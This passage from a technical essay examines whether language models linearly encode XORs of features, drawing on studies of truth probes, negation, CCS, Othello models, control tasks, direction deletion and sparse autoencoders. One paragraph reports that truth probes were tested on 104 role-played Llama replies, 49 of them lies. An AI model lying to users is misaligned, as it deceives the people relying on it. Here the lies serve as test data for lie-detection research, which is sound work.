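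A third experiment effectively used an XOR of three features. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong topic whenever a text is about a company. Whether she would give a particular answer is then the XOR of "the answer is right" and "the text is about a company". The first of these is itself an XOR of the correct choice and the attached choice. In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's answers on the texts about companies and still did well on the others. PCA and k-means mostly identified the right topic.

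A model could represent this XOR of three features strongly, although Shah's decay postulate would suggest that it is weak. The XOR has a simple meaning, because it predicts what the character will say next, even though it looks complicated when written in terms of choices and topics.

### Truth, negation and the underlying fact

Statements about the world give rise to the same choice of description. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied true and false statements on six topics, including cities, chemical elements and inventors, together with their negations. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and they took activations from layer 12 over the last token. They approximate each activation as

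μ + τt_G + τpt_P.

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and type (plain or negated), so it already includes the separate effect of negation. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both plain and negated statements. The second direction, t_P, does so for plain statements but points from true to false for negated ones.

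| Statement | True? | Underlying fact holds? | Along t_G | Along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun is a star | yes | yes | + | + |
| The Sun is a planet | no | no | − | − |
| The Sun is not a planet | yes | no | + | − |
| The Sun is not a star | no | yes | − | + |

The product τp is the XOR of truth and negation apart from its sign, so t_P is an XOR direction. It also indicates whether the underlying fact holds. If we write f = τp for that fact, then τ = fp, and the same approximation becomes

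μ + ft_P + fpt_G.

In this second description of the same activations, t_P is the direction of a basic feature and t_G is the direction of an XOR. It may even follow the order of computation more closely, since a model can look up whether the Sun is a star before it accounts for "not".

Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions on all topics but one and tested them on the remaining one. The AUROC along t_G was close to 1 for both plain and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for plain statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as expected from the table. After they removed differences between topics and averaged over individual statements, the first two principal components explained more than 60% of the remaining variance and were almost parallel to t_G and t_P. In the raw activations, the same two components explained only about 10%. They also found a similar pair of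 directions in models from Google and Mistral and in the chat version of LLaMA-2-13B, the model that Marks used.

### Why probes trained on plain statements fail

As in the worked model of probe failure, a probe trained on plain statements alone learns a mixture, here t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the part of the activation that depends on truth is τ(t_G − t_P), so the probe gives them a score of

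τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

This holds even if the two directions are not at right angles. The scores are reversed if t_P is the longer of the two.

Bürger and colleagues found that a direction learned from plain statements about cities also worked on plain statements about science but not on negated statements, which matches Marks's results. Adding negated statements to the training set solved the problem.

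CCS avoids this failure when the contrast pair is a statement and its negation. Both texts concern the same underlying fact, so t_P cancels in their difference and only t_G remains. Bürger and colleagues found that, even with t_P cancelled, this version averaged 84.8% accuracy on topics left out of training, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression trained with labels.

A probe that separates truth from its XOR with negation can still be unreliable on other data. Bürger and colleagues also tested 104 replies that Llama had given in role-played conversations, 49 of them lies. Logistic regression averaged only 79% accuracy on these, even when trained on both plain and negated statements. Their own method was 94% accurate. It projects the activations onto t_G and a negation direction, then fits a logistic regression to those two numbers.

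Truth may also interact with topic. When Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from the training activations, a new direction could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, but it did not work for other topics. A direction that indicates truth for only one topic is an interaction between the two. This direction could come from useful features, such as how strongly a city's name suggests a country, so it is not clear evidence of an arbitrary XOR.

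### A small model in which the XOR dominates

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, preprint, July 2026) gives a clear case of reversed scores. It studied 14 small language models and tested the effect of negation on one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Each fact appeared in four forms: plain and true, plain and false, negated and true, and negated and false. The averages for the four forms give one truth direction for plain statements, t_A, and another for negated statements, t_N. Their sum is proportional to t_G and their difference to t_P.

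On facts left out of training, a direction fitted to plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. This means it ranked true negated statements below false ones more than 90% of the time. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements, so the activations did linearly encode whether they were true.

The cosine of the angle between t_A and t_N was −0.415. If the two vectors are equally long, t_G and t_P are at right angles, and t_P contributes

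(1 + 0.415) / (1 − 0.415) ≈ 2.4

times as much variance as t_G. At this layer, in other words, the XOR of truth and negation was more salient than truth itself. Poulis and colleagues found the same order at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the reverse in later layers. If salience is the test of which feature is basic, the result can depend on the layer.

Vicidomini also looked for the main direction in the differences between true and false versions of a statement, with plain and negated pairs mixed together. The calculation used no information about which pairs contained "not" or which version was true. The resulting direction was almost parallel to t_P (a cosine of 0.959) and far from t_G (0.157).

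This result follows from the negative cosine between t_A and t_N, which means that t_P is longer than t_G. Apart from their signs, the differences are proportional to t_G + t_P for plain pairs and t_G − t_P for negated ones. When both types are equally common, the method finds the longer of t_G and t_P, provided that they are roughly at right angles. Vicidomini describes this as recovering the polarity direction without labels, but t_P separates statements by whether their underlying fact holds, not by whether they are negated. An unsupervised search for truth would therefore have found the wrong feature here, as CCS did with the bananas.

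These results come from one small model and a single independent researcher. The larger studies also found two directions, but the ratio of 2.4 may not hold for other models.

### Othello and the colour of the discs

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random games to predict legal next moves, given only the squares played so far, in order. The model's first choice was illegal in 0.01% of cases.

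Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty had error rates of 20.4% to 23.1%, depending on the layer. On a network with random weights, the rates were 26.7% to 28.9%. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained model. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

The experiment described earlier, from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), used the same model. Linear probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and their error rate fell from 9.1% in the first layer to 0.4% in the seventh. Linear probes for colour had an error rate of at least 25%, somewhat worse than those of Li and colleagues. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the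 same accuracies for "mine" and "yours" on a separately trained model.

The error rates for colour understate how poorly the probe did on discs, because empty squares are easy to recognise. After t moves, 4 + t of the 64 squares hold a disc, which averages about 53% over a full game. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would have an error rate of about 27%. If all the errors were on discs, error rates of 25% and 20.4% would mean that the probe got 47% and 38% of the discs wrong. The colour of the discs was therefore barely decodable, although the model represented their owner almost perfectly.

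### Is it really a counterexample?

The strongest version of RAX does not depend on which features are basic. It implies that if any two features in a row of the table at the start of this section are linearly decodable, the third is too. In Othello, the owner of each disc is decodable and its colour is not, so this version of RAX is false if whose turn it is can also be decoded.

Nobody appears to have published a linear probe for this feature on the Othello model, but there is good reason to expect one to succeed. Black plays the odd-numbered moves and white the even-numbered ones, if we ignore the occasional turn on which a player has no legal move. In GPT-style models such as this one, the initial activation is usually the sum of a learned vector for the move and another for its position in the list. There are 60 possible moves and at most 60 positions, so there are at most 120 such vectors,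 while an activation has 512 entries. Unless the vectors line up in an unusual way, some weighted sum of the entries equals +1 at odd positions and −1 at even ones, whatever the move.

The nonlinear probes could still read colour in later layers, so those layers keep at least some of this information, though possibly in another form. In the seventh layer, these probes had an error rate of 1.3%, and the linear probes for the owner had one of 0.4%. A disc's colour and owner together reveal whose turn it is, so the probes' readings of a single disc would give the turn with about 97% accuracy, even if all the errors were on discs.

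Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. These heads switch between attending to odd and even positions at each step, so they must have access to the position's parity. None of this proves that a linear probe for parity would work in the middle layers, where colour probes fail. The counterexample is strong, but it still needs this test, which would be easy because the model's weights are public.

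Representing colour would do little to help the model predict legal moves, since the rule is the same for both players once the discs are "mine" and "yours". The number of discs on the board is a more likely obstacle than lack of space, because one dimension per square for each of empty, owner and colour would use only 192 of the 512 dimensions. About 34 squares hold a disc on average, but the constructions that make many XORs readable at once work best when few features are true at a time, which may be more common in language than on an Othello board.

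The owner of a disc is also a feature that the model uses. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a vector to the activations and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the change to 0.10 with it. Changing the disc's colour with a nonlinear probe, as Li and colleagues had done, worked about equally well, at 0.12. We would expect similar results, because changing a disc's colour also changes its owner if the player to move stays the same.

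The same model also represents an XOR of colours. For a disc that was already on the board, "this move turned it over" is the XOR of "it was black before" and "it is black now". Linear probes detected which discs a move had turned over with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of up to 97%. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted this direction from the activations, the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if the disc had not turned over, and the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

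## What a successful probe shows about the model

A linear probe's accuracy directly supports only the claim that a feature can be linearly decoded from the model's activations. Researchers often draw the stronger conclusion that the model computes the feature and uses it. For example, a probe can decode the XOR of has_true and has_banana almost perfectly, although the model has no evident use for it.

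| Claim about a feature f | How it can be false for an XOR | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The probe detects f and not something that accompanies f in this dataset | Where both features are rare, OR gives nearly the same answers | Accuracy for each of the four combinations, on new kinds of text |
| The activations contain a single signal for f | The probe adds up many features that are each weakly related to f | The same direction still works when those features change |
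| The model computes f for a purpose | The interaction is a by-product of other computation | Comparison with shuffled networks and with arbitrary XORs |
| The model uses f | No later step depends on the direction | Interventions on the activations |

Marks doubted that the fairly small models in the original CCS experiments could judge whether a sentence like "The sentiment of this review is positive" was correct, yet probes for correctness worked. He suggested that these probes might combine other features. Suppose models represent XORs of features that record whether a single word is present. The XOR of "contains 'great'" and "contains 'positive'" tends to be false when the sentence is correct and true when it is incorrect. A probe that adds up such XORs for "great", "awesome" and similar words could score well without relying on any judgement of sentiment.

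### Features that a model keeps without needing them

Networks often retain information that does not help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still detected tense in new sentences with 78–83% accuracy, almost the same as for networks trained on an equal amount of data with mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the networks started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to 61–63%, against a baseline of 50%.

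In another experiment, a network had to decide whether two artificial strings began with the same letter. The letter "c" was inserted at random into half of the strings, so it was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. In smaller networks the probe did worse while accuracy on the task stayed the same, so spare capacity may help a network retain irrelevant information.

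These networks were simpler than transformers, and the probes had a hidden layer. Also, the letter "c" is already in the input, so the network only has to preserve it, whereas the XOR of two separate words is not linearly decodable until a nonlinear step makes the words interact. The results of Ravichander and colleagues therefore help explain why has_true and has_banana remain decodable even when they aren't needed, but not why their XOR is decodable. A successful XOR probe is better evidence of computation than a successful probe for a single word, although the computation may have had another purpose.

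Philosophers have tried to state what more a representation requires. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

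The first condition is very weak for an XOR. If a and b are independent and each is true half of the time, their XOR has one bit of entropy. Knowing a and b determines their XOR, so any activation that carries both features carries the full bit, even if the four combinations form a square and no linear probe can read it. A successful linear probe also shows that a single weighted sum can extract the information, which makes it easier for later layers to use, but it does not show that they use it. Yetman compares this with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the printing works but does not represent the ink for someone who only uses the map to navigate. As far as anyone knows, the activations could likewise carry information about has_true⊕has_banana that the model does not use.

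### What control labels rule out

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same label everywhere it occurred. They compared probes for these labels with probes for parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model.

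| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The probes are equally good at parts of speech, but the one with a hidden layer is far better at learning arbitrary labels, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer simply because that layer makes each word easier to identify.

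Even the linear probe learned most of the random labels, because the labels depend only on the word and ELMo's activations identify words well. A high score on a control task may therefore reflect information in the activations as well as the probe's ability to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks for this reason. Its own probe reached 74.48% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests had shown the opposite.

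RAX makes the same difficulty more serious. Labels from has_true⊕has_banana are an arbitrary function of two words, much as a control label is an arbitrary function of one. A researcher who probes for a compound feature could use arbitrary XORs of its parts as an additional control. In Marks's city data, probes decoded has_not⊕label, which corresponds to whether the city is in the country, but they decoded has_alice⊕has_not about as well. The meaningful XOR has almost no selectivity by this standard, so the fact that a probe can decode it is not enough to show that the model computes it for a purpose.

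Random labels make a more informative control when they preserve a particular shortcut that a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

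For the city statements, a similar control would give each city-country pair one random label and use it for every version of the statement. If a probe predicts these labels on the test set, it is recognising pairs from training. Keeping all versions of a statement on the same side of the train-test split prevents this. Neither step detects a probe that has learned OR instead of XOR, so the 75% baseline still applies.

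Comparing the model with a shuffled network, as Marks did, tests whether the model's linear representation of the XOR depends on training. A representation that depends on training could still be a by-product.

### Why accuracy needs a margin beside it

Suppose that δ is perpendicular to the separate effects and a tenth as long as u, the effect of feature a. The average distance from an activation to the XOR probe's threshold is then a quarter of δ's length, or 2.5% of u's length. For a probe for a, the average distance is 50% of u's length. Both probes can be 100% accurate if there is very little scatter along δ. But a change of topic or style that shifts the activations by 2.5% of u's length in the wrong direction would move a typical activation to the XOR probe's threshold and hardly affect the probe for a.

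Reporting both the distance between the class averages and the scatter along the probe's direction would show this difference. It would also help compare results across models, since two accuracies of 99% can come from interactions of very different sizes. The model may still use a feature with a small margin, just as it may use one with low variance.

### Removing a direction and what survives

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting a probe's direction to test whether a model uses a feature can leave the feature in place. In one task, networks were trained to compute parity, which is an XOR of many inputs. They read a string of zeros and ones and reported after each digit whether the number of ones so far was odd. In a four-layer Mamba network, a probe read the parity with 98.7% accuracy. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a newly trained probe reached 98.8%.

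He explains this with an example in which a network stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y). A probe may use only the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read the label perfectly. Performance collapses if the rest of the network reads the first entry and doesn't change if it reads the second. Either way, the experiment hasn't tested whether the network can manage without the label, because the second entry still contains it.

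Jiang then deleted directions one at a time, training a new probe after each deletion, until probes did no better than chance or he had deleted 100 directions. On parity and a related task, deleting a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 3.9%. In one run, the probe fell to chance after 23 deletions but the network still solved the task, so solving it did not require the parity to be linearly decodable at that layer.

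These networks were small. In the two pretrained ones he tested this way, with 130 and 160 million parameters, the probes usually stayed above chance even after 256 deletions. He also found a case where the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random direction, so deleting it could hardly have had an effect. XORs with low salience are especially likely to cause this problem.

For a single XOR, the algebra of the interaction term δ suggests deleting the direction of δ instead of the probe's direction. A probe's weights depend on the noise as well as the signal, so they usually do not point along δ. If the angle between them is 60 degrees, deleting the probe's direction leaves 87% of the length of δ. Deleting the direction of δ removes all of it, so the four averages become the corners of a parallelogram again. In Jiang's example, the equivalent step is to delete the direction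 (1, 1), which removes both copies of the label.

Deleting δ, the direction of the interaction between a and b, also deletes any part of their separate effects that lies along δ, so the researcher has to check that a and b are still decodable. Later layers may then make a and b interact again. If the model's output doesn't change, the model may still use the XOR, having recomputed it in a later layer. A researcher can guard against this by also deleting the interaction at every later layer and relevant position, re-estimating δ each time.

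Adding a multiple of δ to the activation changes the XOR without changing a or b, but it creates a state that no text produces, such as one where a is true, b is false and their XOR is also false. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed the output through a normally dormant pathway. Such an effect would show that the direction can influence the model, but not that it ordinarily does.

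### A protocol for testing one XOR

The checks can be combined into one experiment, which needs a model whose activations are accessible.

1. Write texts in which all four combinations of a and b are equally common, using several templates. Keep every version of the same statement on the same side of the split, and reserve one template for testing.
2. At each layer, train probes for a, b and a⊕b with the same penalty on large weights. Report the XOR probe's accuracy for each combination. With 500 test texts per combination, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points at an accuracy of 90%.
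3. Measure the length of δ relative to the separate effects. Noise makes a simple estimate too long, so estimate δ on two halves of the data and take the dot product of the results, which on average equals its squared length.
4. Repeat the measurements on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and train control probes on random labels for each statement.
5. Delete the direction of δ, train new probes to confirm that only the XOR has become undecodable, and let the model continue. Compare the effect on its predictions with that of deleting random directions that carry equal variance.

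The last step is difficult because nobody can say in advance how has_true⊕has_banana should affect a model's predictions. But the predictions also have an interaction term, o₁₁ − o₁₀ − o₀₁ + o₀₀, where o₀₀, o₁₀, o₀₁ and o₁₁ are the average log-probabilities of some next word for the four combinations. If the model uses the XOR for this prediction, the interaction should be smaller after the deletion.

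| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The XOR probe stays at 75% or below, although probes for a and b are almost perfect | The layer has no sizeable interaction. If this holds at every layer and position tested, the pair is a counterexample to RAX |
| The XOR is equally decodable in the shuffled network | The architecture and input are enough, so the result says little about training |
| The XOR is decodable only in the trained network, and deleting δ does no more than deleting a random direction | The XOR is probably a by-product, at least for these texts |
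| Deleting δ changes the predictions but not their interaction | Other features that overlap with δ are probably responsible |
| Deleting δ makes the interaction in the predictions much smaller, and random directions do not | The model probably uses the XOR, or a feature that shares its direction |

Decoding the XOR of one pair of features is only weak evidence that the model represents XORs of arbitrary pairs. To test the general claim, a researcher would need a list of features chosen without regard to their XORs and a random sample of pairs from that list. If 100 randomly chosen pairs all had decodable XORs, we could be about 95% confident that at least 97% of the pairs on the list do.

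### Searching among exponentially many candidates

Marks worried about methods that quickly collect features with some property and then examine them more closely. For example, to find a probe that detects whether a model believes a statement, researchers might collect many probes that separate true statements from false ones, discard those that track what clever people think is true, and use the rest. If every XOR can be a candidate, the collection could be exponentially larger than expected.

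Suppose 20 unrelated features each have the same value in every training text. The XOR of truth with any group of these features then either always agrees with truth on the training texts or always disagrees with it. There are 2^20 such groups, counting the empty one, so about a million candidates fit the labels equally well, which is too many to inspect by hand.

Labelled texts can eliminate candidates much faster. If the 20 features take random values in each text, a wrong candidate has an even chance of giving the wrong answer, so each text eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 30 texts, the expected number of wrong candidates is about 0.001. The number of texts needed grows in proportion to the number of unrelated features, not the number of XORs.

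In Marks's example, researchers may have no reliable labels for statements on which clever people are wrong. Without those labels, they could not separate truth from human opinion even if the model had no XORs. XORs add to the difficulty when nobody knows which features to vary, or when each candidate takes a lot of work to investigate. The search method also limits the number of candidates. For example, running CCS from 50 starting points produces at most 50 probes, though all of them may be wrong.

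### Whether sparse autoencoders would list XORs

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Interpretability researchers use the dictionary as a list of candidate features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) describes the autoencoder's training loss as the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for every dictionary element in use. The number of elements in use has no useful gradient, so researchers replace it with a smooth approximation.

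The penalty disfavors XORs. Suppose two features a and b have an interaction δ outside the plane of their separate effects. Each dictionary below can exactly rebuild the averages for all four combinations of a and b, but the dictionaries differ in how many elements they use per text, on average.

| Dictionary elements | a and b each true in half of the texts | a and b each true in 1% of the texts |
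|---|---|---|
| a, b and a⊕b | 1.50 | 0.0398 |
| a, b and "a and b" | 1.25 | 0.0201 |
| "only a", "only b" and "both" | 0.75 | 0.0199 |

The dictionary with the XOR uses the most active elements in both cases. When a and b are rare, it uses about twice as many as the others, because the XOR is true nearly every time either feature is. The dictionary of exclusive combinations uses the fewest for one pair, but it does not extend well to many features, since a text with ten true features would need an element for that exact set of ten.

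The autoencoder may also leave the interaction out. On balanced data, and with δ orthogonal to the separate effects, omitting it adds ‖δ‖²/16 to the average squared error, while including an element for "a and b" adds λ/4 to the sparsity penalty. The element therefore lowers the total loss only if ‖δ‖² is greater than 4λ, whereas an element for a does so once ‖u‖² exceeds 2λ. A weak XOR could then remain in the reconstruction error, where a probe might still find it. Training XOR probes separately on the reconstructions and on the errors would test this.

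Autoencoders can learn composed features when those features are rare and strong. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained autoencoders on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 possible occupations. They looked for features that combine a word with its grammatical position, such as "the subject is 'actor'". For each feature, they measured how often an element of the autoencoder was more active on a sentence with the feature than on one without it, so 50% is chance. Without any labels for these features, the autoencoders averaged between 73% and 98%, depending on the model. Each occupation fills a given position in only about one sentence in 77, so these features satisfy the sparsity penalty, unlike a balanced XOR.

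An autoencoder's list is therefore likely to omit many directions that a supervised probe can find. The omissions make the list more manageable for the kind of search Marks described, but if an XOR is missing from it, that is not evidence that the model doesn't represent the XOR.

### Features with more than one dimension

If a, b and their XOR each have a direction, we might describe them as a single three-dimensional feature. Under a test given by Engels and colleagues, such a description is unnecessary if the feature is reducible, meaning that some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. The models they studied arrange the days of the week in a circle, which does not split neatly in either way.

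Two independent features without an interaction count as reducible, since the averages for the four combinations of a and b form a square that splits into a and b. With an interaction, the four averages form a tetrahedron, which has no independent parts. It is still reducible, because three of its corners lie in a plane and the fourth does not, so it splits into parts that never occur together, such as "only a", "only b" and "both". Arbitrary XORs would therefore not count as irreducibly multi-dimensional features, but they would show that an account with only directions for a and b is incomplete.

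The weekday circles also show how to test whether a model uses a structure found in its activations. Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In the early layers, they changed the position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. This affected the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about a different day. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model can contain a clear geometric structure without using it successfully for the obvious task.

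### Words bound to roles

A different account of structure starts from the order of words. A plain sum of directions for "actor", "see" and "chef" is the same whoever does the seeing. Zhang and McCoy instead describe an activation as a set of fillers, such as words, that the model binds to roles, such as subject and object. Each binding multiplies every entry of a filler vector f by every entry of a role vector r, and the activation is a linear function of the sum:

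h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + c.

Here W is a matrix and c is a constant vector. On this account, a linear probe for the subject reverses W as far as possible and extracts the filler of the subject role. Probes that Zhang and McCoy calculated from a fitted version of the formula were about as accurate as probes trained in the usual way. The study included Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B and, like Marks's main experiment, used activations over the full stop.

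Binding can produce XORs within a single pair. If a filler vector is (1, a) and a role vector is (1, b), with a and b equal to +1 or −1, their products are 1, a, b and ab. Linear combinations of these products can express any Boolean function of a and b. Some of these XORs are useful. In sentences where an actor sees a chef or a chef sees an actor, the actor is the one who sees if exactly one of "the actor comes first" and "the sentence is passive" is true. A model that binds "actor" to the role of the one who sees must therefore represent the XOR of word order and passive voice.

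However, the formula only adds different pairs together. If the speaker's name fills one role and "not" fills another, replacing "Bob" with "Alice" shifts the activation by the same vector whether or not the statement is negated. The interaction term is zero, so has_alice⊕has_not should not be linearly separable. Marks's result requires something this simple version leaves out, such as a role for the speaker that changes when the statement contains "not".

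The measurements are consistent with such interactions. In the embedding model ModernBERT, replacing the subject shifted the activation in similar directions across different sentences, with an average cosine of 0.89. Two equally long shifts with that cosine differ by a vector 47% as long as either shift. This difference is the interaction between the subject and the rest of the sentence. For the three language models, the fitted formula explained more than 60% of the variance. The remaining variance, less than 40%, could come from interactions or from anything else the formula omits.

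The unexplained part had little effect on the one behaviour Zhang and McCoy tested. They asked the models to complete a second sentence with the subject of the first, and changed the subject by activation patching. Shifts calculated from the formula had almost exactly the same effects as replacing the real activations, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and positions. At least for this task, the models appear to rely mainly on the additive structure.

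Being able to decode arbitrary XORs is not strong evidence against structured features, because bindings could account for most of what a model uses while smaller interactions make many other combinations decodable. A researcher could test this directly on Marks's city statements by fitting the formula with separate roles for speaker, negation, city and country, then training one XOR probe on the fitted activations and another on what the formula leaves unexplained. The fitted activations have no interaction between speaker and negation by construction, so if the XOR is decodable from the original activations, its signal must come from the unexplained part.
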